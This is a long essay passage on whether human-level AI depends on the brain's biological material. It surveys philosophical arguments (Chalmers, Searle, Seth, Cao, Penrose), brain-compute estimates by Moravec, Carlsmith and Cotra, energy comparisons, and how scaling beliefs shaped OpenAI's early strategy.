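In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) imagines replacing his neurons with silicon chips, one by one. Each chip takes in the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and sends out the same signals in response. Once two neighbouring neurons are chips, a digital connection can replace the chemistry between them. By the end his whole brain is silicon, and he behaves exactly as before.

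If the silicon brain has no experience, Chalmers's own experience must have disappeared along the way. It might have vanished suddenly when a single chip went in, but such a jump would be unlike anything in the known laws of nature. Or it might have faded. In that case a half-silicon Chalmers at a basketball game would exclaim over the players' bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only tepid pink. He would be fully rational but wrong about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain is conscious.

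This reasoning is unnecessary for intelligence, because each chip does whatever its neuron did, so the behaviour stays the same by definition. If such chips are possible, silicon can be as intelligent as Chalmers. But the thought experiment gives no reason to believe that they are possible, since it assumes them at the start. Chalmers says there is little evidence that silicon could not do a neuron's job. He adds that his principle would survive even if it couldn't, because the principle covers only systems with the same organisation as a conscious one. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation. In such a world, though, the scaling argument could succeed only if machines could be intelligent without being organised like brains.

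### Different brains, the same cells

Clever animals have evolved separately several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. An octopus today has about 500 million neurons, only about a third of them in its brain, and can solve puzzles to get food. Crows and parrots evolved their cleverness separately from apes, and their brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes experiments in which even fruit flies, with around 200,000 neurons, pay attention to one object over another and change their preference in response to rewards.

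This separate evolution, which Moravec cited in 1976, is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular brain layout. But it is weak evidence about materials, because all these animals think with neurons, and the cells are alike even in fine detail. The philosopher John Bickle points to a chain of molecules that turns short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Ken Aizawa, who defends multiple realizability, replies that the proteins in this chain differ between species. That's true, but since they are all proteins, the differences don't show that intelligence can run on a very different material.

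The lack of any natural intelligence without neurons isn't strong evidence that intelligence requires them. Evolution has only had living cells to work with, so we would see intelligence in nature only in living cells whether or not it needed them.

### Do networks and brains represent things alike?

Newer evidence comes from inside neural networks, which turn each input, such as a picture, into a long list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should recover the same world behind them.

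To compare two networks, the team gave both the same pictures. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours in each network, which are the pictures with the most similar representations. They then counted how many neighbours appeared on both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both, from 0 to 1. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks agreed with one another more closely. The team also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, even though it had learned only from text.

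Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect this. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so a network that learns more tasks has fewer options. A larger network is also more likely to find the best representation if there is one. In a simplified world they can prove that networks converge. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. It does best if the similarity between their representations equals, up to a constant,

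log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would if unrelated, their similarity is log 8, whether the network learns from recordings, pictures or words. The proof assumes that each observation captures everything about the event, which a caption never does. In a test, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision networks.

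The agreement is still modest. Scores between language and vision models reached 0.16, so about five in six neighbours differed. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong alignment.

Some other evidence for convergence may result from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that measures of overall layout give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers to compare. The team corrected for both problems by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's picture of a dog might be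 paired with the other's caption about a bridge, and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the growing similarity in overall layout then disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so networks may still be converging on an overall layout.

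Networks may also represent a question in the same way but reason about it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports this pattern in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On one measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from their shared design. The paper compares the pattern with mammals, which have very similar early visual areas but quite different areas for planning and decisions.

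All these networks run on chips, so their agreement with one another can't show that the material is irrelevant. Comparisons with people are a better test. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found substantial similarity between representations in networks and in the brain, and they reproduced a finding that the distances between colours in a model trained on text closely match those in human perception. They also warn that developers often try to imitate people, which could make networks resemble brains even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. The findings suggest that chips can reproduce a good part of perception, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. The scaling argument would still hold if the likeness were superficial, because a machine could solve the same problems with quite different representations.

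### Searle's room and Seth's living brains

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous objection to computational functionalism. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

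The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system and the understanding belongs to the whole. Chalmers defends a version of this reply about conscious experience by imagining a brain being turned into the room in small steps. First, a separate tiny person takes over each neuron's job. These people then gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does it all. Chalmers argues that if the brain was conscious and its organisation never changed, the final system is conscious too, though the person doing the work need not share its experiences.

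Searle's objection is that a program alone could never produce understanding. It doesn't rule out intelligence in the sense of problem-solving, because Searle assumes from the start that the Chinese room's answers are good. In a later discussion of replacing neurons with chips, Searle mentioned that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient or impair the brain in some other way. Chalmers sets this case aside because the brain's organisation would have changed. A defender of the scaling argument should worry about this case most, but the Chinese room gives no reason to expect it.

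Seth's objection concerns consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though he doesn't think all of them are. Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different machines, but a brain has no clear line between what it does and what it is. For example, some of the electrical spikes neurons use to signal also seem to protect them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Seth also draws on the argument that keeping software independent of its hardware takes constant error correction, which uses energy. Brains are very energy-efficient, so if they compute at all, they probably do it in a way that can't be separated from their tissue.

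In his commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. In response to the slogan that a simulated storm gets nobody wet, a reader commenting on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. The two sides dispute whether consciousness is more like the storm or the calculator. Problem-solving is clearly like the calculator, because a proof found by a simulated mathematician is just as valid.

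Seth considers conscious machines unlikely on the present path but doesn't rule them out, and he thinks they would become more plausible as AI became more like a brain or a living thing. His view could still threaten the scaling argument indirectly, because he allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) separates two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, computers can't be conscious because they can't achieve some crucial capacity. In the second, a computer could match a conscious being in every important psychological respect and still not be conscious. Only the first version threatens the scaling argument, and that version would be wrong if a machine showed the capacity.

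### Can anything else do exactly what a brain does?

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that others have been too quick to find multiple realization. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different realizations of a corkscrew, because the metals do the same job in the same way. In a true case, two systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences help to explain how each performs it. In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro accept camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects as a true case, which they had denied in 2012.

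Polger and Shapiro reject the standard examples from the brain. In one experiment, scientists rerouted the visual nerves of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets learned to see with it, but they saw worse than other ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro say the function was not the same. Shapiro also presents defenders with a dilemma. Two systems that work in the same way are not different realizations, he argues, but if they work in different ways, science will find little that is true of both except "numbingly dull" laws, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

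Some critics consider this test too strict. Carrie Figdor cites brain-imaging studies in which different areas become active when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps working by compensating for damage, and that this compensation is what makes them interesting.

Polger and Shapiro's objection is about whether different creatures share the same mental states. They accept that some true cases exist and deny only that they are common, so they don't show that chips can't do intellectual work. The dull law is also all that a lab needs, since a lab that wants a machine to prove theorems needn't care whether the machine is like a mathematician in any other way.

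Cao's objection is closer to the scaling argument because it is about function. She argues that what a brain does severely limits the materials that could do it. One of her examples is nitric oxide, which affects neurons by spreading freely through cell membranes. Seth explains that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. In a more playful example, Cao says that probably no set of materials could look green and do everything a brain does, even though the brain's colour plays no part in its work.

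Cao answers the argument that a solution is a solution, whatever produces it, by distinguishing the output from the process. A chess move is the same whether a player makes it by hand or a program displays it on a screen, but the process behind it may still need a particular material. This is a good objection to the claim that machines and people share a mental process, but the scaling argument depends only on the output being good enough. Cao says her doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and she cites networks for vision, hearing and language as relatively successful alternatives to the brain.

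Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind, denies that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in another material makes sense. Similarity of function comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two signals that used to coincide might arrive slightly apart. As more chips were added, the differences would accumulate, first inside the brain and then in behaviour. He also suspects that experience depends partly on brain waves, large-scale rhythms of electrical activity that ordinary computers lack.

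Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy. The same input can produce a range of outputs, so a chip only needs to produce one within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so a chip that was close enough on each operation could still drift away from the original over time. Both points can be true. People drift too, and someone whose brain had developed differently over ten years might be no less intelligent. Exact timing matters for catching a ball, but a millisecond's delay in a thought would matter for few scientific problems.

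Godfrey-Smith's conclusion is about consciousness, and he says his objection leaves open whether an ordinary computer could reproduce everything that matters. He also thinks people may be able to build a machine with the right physical rhythms, so on his view even consciousness might not need life. *Minds, machines, and molecules* argues that some existing molecular machines meet his fine-grained criteria. Cao makes a stronger claim, since she thinks the laws of nature may make it impossible to build a full duplicate of a brain from other materials. Even if she is right, human-level AI could still be possible, just as engineers have built aircraft without duplicating a bird.

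### Bodies and non-computable thought

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced nurse walking into a ward sees at once which patient needs help, without going through a list of facts to decide which ones matter. Dreyfus thought this ability came from having a body, needs and long practice in a world shared with other people. He argued that programmers could never write it all down, because they would need further rules for when to apply each rule, without end. Later work on embodied cognition similarly treats thinking as a continuous interaction between brain, body and surroundings. Some of its supporters describe this interaction with equations for change over time, without mentioning computation.

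Dreyfus's objection bears directly on intelligence. It has held up well against programs built from hand-written rules, and Sutton's bitter lesson is partly a record of their failures. That part of the objection doesn't apply to neural networks, because nobody writes their rules. His remaining claim is that a system can't learn enough without a body, which has something in common with LeCun's case for world models that learn from sights and sounds. But a body doesn't have to be alive. A robot controlled by chips has one, and a simulated world may provide some of the same practice. If Dreyfus is right, human-level AI will be harder to build and may need experience that text can't supply, but chips could still run it.

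The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made a much bolder claim in 1989, that some human thought is beyond any computation. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A program that only produces proofs by such rules will never prove that statement.
2. Human mathematicians can see that the statement is true.
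3. Therefore no such program captures everything that mathematicians can do.

Penrose suggested that the brain gets this ability from physics that no computer can reproduce. If he were right, chips could never fully match human intelligence.

Most critics attack the second step. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. A mathematician who sees that it is true must therefore know that the rules are consistent. People can know this about some simple sets of rules, but a program using stronger rules can prove it too. Penrose would need to show that people can do what no program can, which means recognising that whatever rules describe their own reasoning are consistent. Nobody has a list of those rules, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

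The mathematical results of 2026 take away most of the practical importance of Penrose's argument, though they don't refute it directly. The argument is about statements that a given set of rules can't prove at all. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs are long chains of steps that a computer can check, so a program that tried every possible chain would have found them eventually. But mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for generations. If AI can solve them by computation, whatever non-computable insight people may have doesn't seem necessary for even the hardest mathematics.

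### What machine performance can settle

When a computer does a job, it shows that the job doesn't require living tissue. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on digital computers, so finding it didn't require living tissue, whatever role nitric oxide or brain rhythms play in the brain. A failure is less conclusive, because the system may have the wrong training or design, or be too small, rather than run on the wrong material.

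Each success also shows only that computers can do one kind of work, whereas human-level AI has to do nearly all kinds. Going from many kinds to nearly all requires a guess about the rest, which is safer if the remaining jobs share nothing that suggests they need biology. So far they don't seem to. For example, the models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* differed widely in how consistently they solved the same problems. All of these models run on digital chips, so the chips can't explain the difference.

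If the material set a limit on intelligence, progress on some kind of work should stop across many designs, sizes and training methods, and systems with living neurons should do better at that work. Researchers have started to connect living neurons to ordinary computers, so they may eventually be able to make this comparison. Without it, even a long halt in progress would be hard to distinguish from a failure of the size premise.

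Performance can't settle whether a machine is conscious. Chalmers imagines a switch that passes control of part of his brain back and forth between neurons and an equivalent silicon circuit. He sees no point in trying it, because he already knows that he would report no change. Even specialists who share most of their assumptions disagree about machine consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue together that consciousness can arise in various physical media, but Schwitzgebel (2026) writes that they disagree about whether computer chips are among them.

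## Measuring AI against the human brain

If intelligence depends on scale rather than material, the human brain indicates how much compute is enough for human-level AI. Anyone who can measure how much processing a brain does can estimate when computers will match it. Researchers have made such estimates since the 1970s.

The human brain gives a basis for estimating both how many operations per second a computer needs to run a system as able as a person and how many operations in total a lab needs to train that system. The early estimates covered only the operations per second needed to run it.

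### From the retina to the whole brain

In 1976 Moravec compared the brain with a computer by estimating how many bits each could change per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not, and that each can switch a thousand times a second, which gives at most 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10, a typical computer in AI labs at the time, could change at most 27 million, so he put the gap at about a factor of a million. He expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power to close it.

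In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy found a way to test whether AI lacked only computing power. By Moravec's figures, existing computers could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only power, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, though very slowly. The same objection applies to every later estimate. A slow computer with the right program would still think, so a computer that can't think at any speed lacks the right program. The best answer to McCarthy is that nobody can develop a program when each test takes two days.

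By 1998 Moravec had a better method, based on the retina, a small piece of nerve tissue whose function scientists understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

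Moravec checked this figure for the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had about a thirtieth of that power, so the two would be evenly matched if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found this plausible, but nobody had measured it. He predicted that computers with the power of a brain would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s. Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that Moravec's forecasts were holding up. A chip that cost about $10,000 that year could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second.

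### Counting spikes

The most thorough estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It grew out of arguments that Amodei suggested as a technical adviser to the foundation. Carlsmith compared four methods. He relied most on counting the signals between neurons and gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the rest of the brain may work differently.

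Neurons pass on their electrical spikes through connections called synapses. His calculation multiplies three numbers:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. By one estimate, an average of 1.8 per second would take more than the whole brain consumes.
- Each spike through a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model. In the simplest model, a spike just adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is a single addition. The higher figure allows for complications.

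The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. We can check it by counting neurons instead. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic detailed model of a neuron, takes about a million FLOP per second, so 100 billion neurons would need 10¹⁷. A much simpler standard model needs about a hundredth of that.

The brain's energy use puts a rough upper limit on how much computation it can do. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

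Other researchers' estimates run from about 10¹² operations per second to 10⁴³, the figure for simulating the brain down to single molecules. The researchers disagree mostly about which details of the brain affect what it can do, and neuroscientists can't yet settle this. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations.

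The minimum computing power needed to match the brain could be lower than Carlsmith's estimate of how much is enough. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. His estimate also assumes the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create.

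### A childhood's worth of compute

A lab also needs to know how much compute it takes to create the software through training. The simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or a little over 30 years.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of the computation a human brain is estimated to do during childhood, which is roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's PaLM passed the childhood figure in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4 used 20 times the childhood figure. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 childhoods. Labs rarely publish these figures now, so the largest training run of 2026 may well be bigger.

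None of these models matches people at everything. The brain estimate may also be too low, but using the top of Carlsmith's main range would raise the mark only to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 also passed. An estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second would raise it to 10³⁰ FLOP, and no known model has come close to that.

A more likely explanation is that a person's training includes the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, whereas a network starts with random parameters. People and language models also divide their compute very differently, with people using a much larger network and much less text. A brain has around a thousand times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters. But someone who read four words a second for 10⁹ seconds, without ever sleeping, would get through only 4 billion words, while Meta's small Llama 3 model learned from roughly 10 trillion. Given these differences, there is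 no reason to expect equal compute to give equal abilities.

This is evidence against the view that a childhood's worth of compute produces an adult's abilities whatever the learning method. But it is consistent with the size premise, which doesn't specify how much compute is enough. The same models also have far more factual knowledge than any person, and the newest have proved theorems that mathematicians could not.

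### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around these uncertainties in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). It estimates when a lab could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's 2022 summary lists six estimates of the compute this would take with 2020 methods. Cotra gave each a weight and reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

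| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
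| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple mark. She thought low values were implausible because human technology is usually less efficient than nature, and because such values implied a good chance that systems from about 2019 were already powerful enough to be transformative.

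The horizon is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change made a system better or worse. For someone playing a slot machine it is less than a second, while for the founder of a company it may be ten years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated that a network as powerful as the brain would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. The scaling laws of the time implied that training it would take about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds. At roughly 10 FLOP per parameter, such a network does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience. Even with a horizon of one second, the training compute is therefore enough for 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about three million years. Cotra was in effect assuming that a machine would need 100,000 times as much experience as a person.

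Progress since 2020 suggests that the lifetime anchor, the lowest, was too low. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, matching Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is ten times the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. The conversion is rough because some inventions save more compute at large scale than at small.

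The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depended on how Cotra weighted them and on how fast she expected compute to grow. She estimated an 8% chance that a lab could train transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050. The blog Cold Takes cited the method's complexity as a reason to trust it less, but still called it the best one available.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected some new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noticed that she had based her rate of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image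 classifiers. She had said that she spent the least time on that part.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, traces most of the error to that rate. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this put the forecast growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently labs use it) at 3.6-fold a year, when it was really 10.7-fold. Over five years, the real rate compounds to about 140,000-fold growth, compared with about 600-fold at the forecast rate. Putting the real growth rates into a later version of the model moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

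The date therefore depended more on growth rates than on the brain estimate. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in that estimate shifts the date by only about a year, so the uncertainty in Carlsmith's range matters much less as long as growth stays that fast. Reaching the higher anchors would take many more years of such growth, and chips, electricity or money could run short first.

Yudkowsky's first objection has held up well, since models have been trained with more compute than a human brain uses in childhood without becoming like people. His second has held up less well. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach since 2020 has been big enough to break the trends, though Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

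In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier, giving a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected.

Her more recent forecasts extrapolate from what models can do, without reference to the brain. In January 2026 she predicted that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time at programming tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called this prediction much too conservative, since a model released in February had already managed about 12 hours, though with a wide margin of error.

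### Do bigger brains make smarter animals?

Branwen's comparison of human brains with scaled-up primate brains comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected in a primate brain of its weight. In rodents, by contrast, neurons become larger and more thinly spread as the brain grows, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

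Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, and sperm whales have the heaviest of all. With this in mind, Moravec suggested in 1976 that individual modern humans were probably not the most intelligent animals. He credited our success to culture, which lets people pass on and combine what they learn. McCarthy replied that we probably are the most intelligent animals.

Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in a brain matters more than its weight, and that their location matters too. In 2014 she and her colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. But nearly 98% were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in planning and reasoning, had 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. Whales are harder to explain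 this way. Also in 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as people have. They used a different counting method, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable.

Brain size predicts cognitive ability better among primates than across mammals in general, just as scaling laws predict more within one family of artificial networks. Even among primates, the effect of size is hard to separate from other factors. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, while GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Either a modest increase in size had an enormous effect, or language, culture and a long childhood explain much of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees.

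Brain size and intelligence are weakly linked in people. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, covering more than 8,000 people, found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and some of that may reflect factors such as childhood nutrition that affect both. This is weak evidence that bigger brains are smarter, but it isn't much evidence against the idea, because healthy human brains differ at most about twofold in size, as Carlsmith notes, and most differ far less. Among language models this similar in size, differences in data and training would also easily hide the effect of size.

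### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to 5.6 megawatt-hours over 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). Training GPT-3, a system much less capable than an adult, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times as much, according to a 2021 estimate by David Patterson and colleagues.

The philosopher Paul Thagard uses this difference as an objection to substrate independence. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that real information processing depends on the material that does it, because all such processing takes energy and the amount depends on the material. A mind that is possible in theory may need more energy than any actual creature or machine could supply.

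Thagard's argument shows that the material affects the cost of intelligence, but not that some materials can't support it. How much the cost matters depends on how much computation the brain does. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts. If that is enough to match a brain, the chip uses 35 times the brain's power, but its electricity costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the electricity costs $7 an hour, still less than many people's wages. However, Thagard estimated in 2002 that the brain does 10²¹ calculations per second, because he counted the work of proteins inside neurons. At that rate, one artificial mind would need a million H100s, 700 megawatts and $70,000 of electricity an hour, which would make his objection a serious one for any lab.

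Much of the computer's disadvantage also comes from its design. Moravec calculated in 1976 that the PDP-10 was ten billion times less energy-efficient than a brain. But a logic gate of the time was only about a hundred times less efficient than a neuron. Most of the waste came from making the machine general-purpose, so that it could run any program.

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked what engineers would gain by giving up that generality. In an ordinary computer, every chip of the same type behaves identically, so a trained network can be copied to a new chip when the old one fails. Making chips behave identically takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power. Hinton proposed cheap, low-power hardware whose parts would all differ slightly, and each network would learn to use the quirks of its own device. Its parameters would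 be useless on any other device, so its knowledge would die with the hardware, much as a person's knowledge dies with the brain. Hinton called this "mortal computation". One such network could teach another only by example, which is slow.

Mortal hardware, whose learned weights work only on one device, might one day run a large network on a few watts. But by 2023 Hinton had come to think that digital systems might have the advantage, because what they learn can be copied and shared, while people can pass on only what they can put into words. Large training runs already share learning this way. Thousands of chips hold copies of the same network, each learns from different text, and the system uses their combined corrections to update every copy.

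Copying also changes the energy comparison. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that each customer's copy of a speech program was "born" fully educated. Raising a million people takes 5.6 million megawatt-hours for their brains alone, whereas a lab uses energy to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Digital chips are also faster than neurons, which rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip can switch more than a billion times. A large model needs so many operations for each word that it can't think a million times faster than a person, but it can easily write faster than anyone can read.

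These advantages have limits. Copies make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may all miscount the same coffee mugs. Most of the sharing also happens during training. A new employee keeps learning on the job, but a typical model's parameters stay fixed once people start using it, so its copies have little new to share until the lab trains it again.

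## What the hypothesis explains about the labs' conduct

The scaling hypothesis could explain the labs' conduct even if it were false, because a lab acts on what its leaders believe. But any ambitious technology company raises money and buys computers, so the explanation is useful only where it predicts conduct that ordinary business motives don't.

### From belief to strategy

Suppose a lab's leaders want to build human-level AI, think that scale is the main thing they lack, and expect enough of it to cost no more than a rich company could raise. They should then do five things:

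1. Raise capital far ahead of revenue. Each step down the loss curve takes several times more compute than the last, so sales of the current model may not pay for the next one.
2. Adopt a legal form that lets them raise that much, since few donors give away billions of dollars a year.
3. Secure chips and electricity early, because factories and power stations take years to build and a rival may buy their output first.
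4. Concentrate on one general model instead of many narrow ones, so that every extra unit of compute improves everything at once.
5. Use their models to speed up their own research. If general ability rises with scale, it should come to include the ability to do AI research.

The scaling hypothesis alone doesn't explain why labs want to build human-level AI or how much compute they expect it to take. Someone who believed in scaling but expected to need as much compute as Cotra's evolution anchor estimates would have no reason to hurry.

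### OpenAI changes its mind

OpenAI's early emails are unusually good evidence because they show its founders changing their view of compute while remaining worried about Google. The worry about Google came first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

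In February 2016, OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, did not think a lack of compute was the main obstacle. He told Musk in an email that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than top people (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*).

By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He said a large cluster had previously let a lab run many experiments at once but not a single larger one, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to make hundreds of chips work on the same experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

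A month later Sutskever proposed expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, with exponentially higher spending on hardware each year after that. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He listed several ideas that were still missing, such as how to build a system that adapts to unfamiliar situations, but he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they could run each relevant experiment in seven to ten days. His position is closer to Moravec's view that computing power produces the ideas than to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis.

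The plan to change OpenAI's legal form followed within weeks. OpenAI has said that in early 2017 its leaders began calculating how much compute AGI might need. They concluded it would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In July, Brockman proposed a for-profit company that would work on both AI research and hardware from 2018, with a government project to follow at an unspecified date. Talks with Musk about this company collapsed in September over how much control he would have. The following January, Brockman reported that the people OpenAI had approached had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

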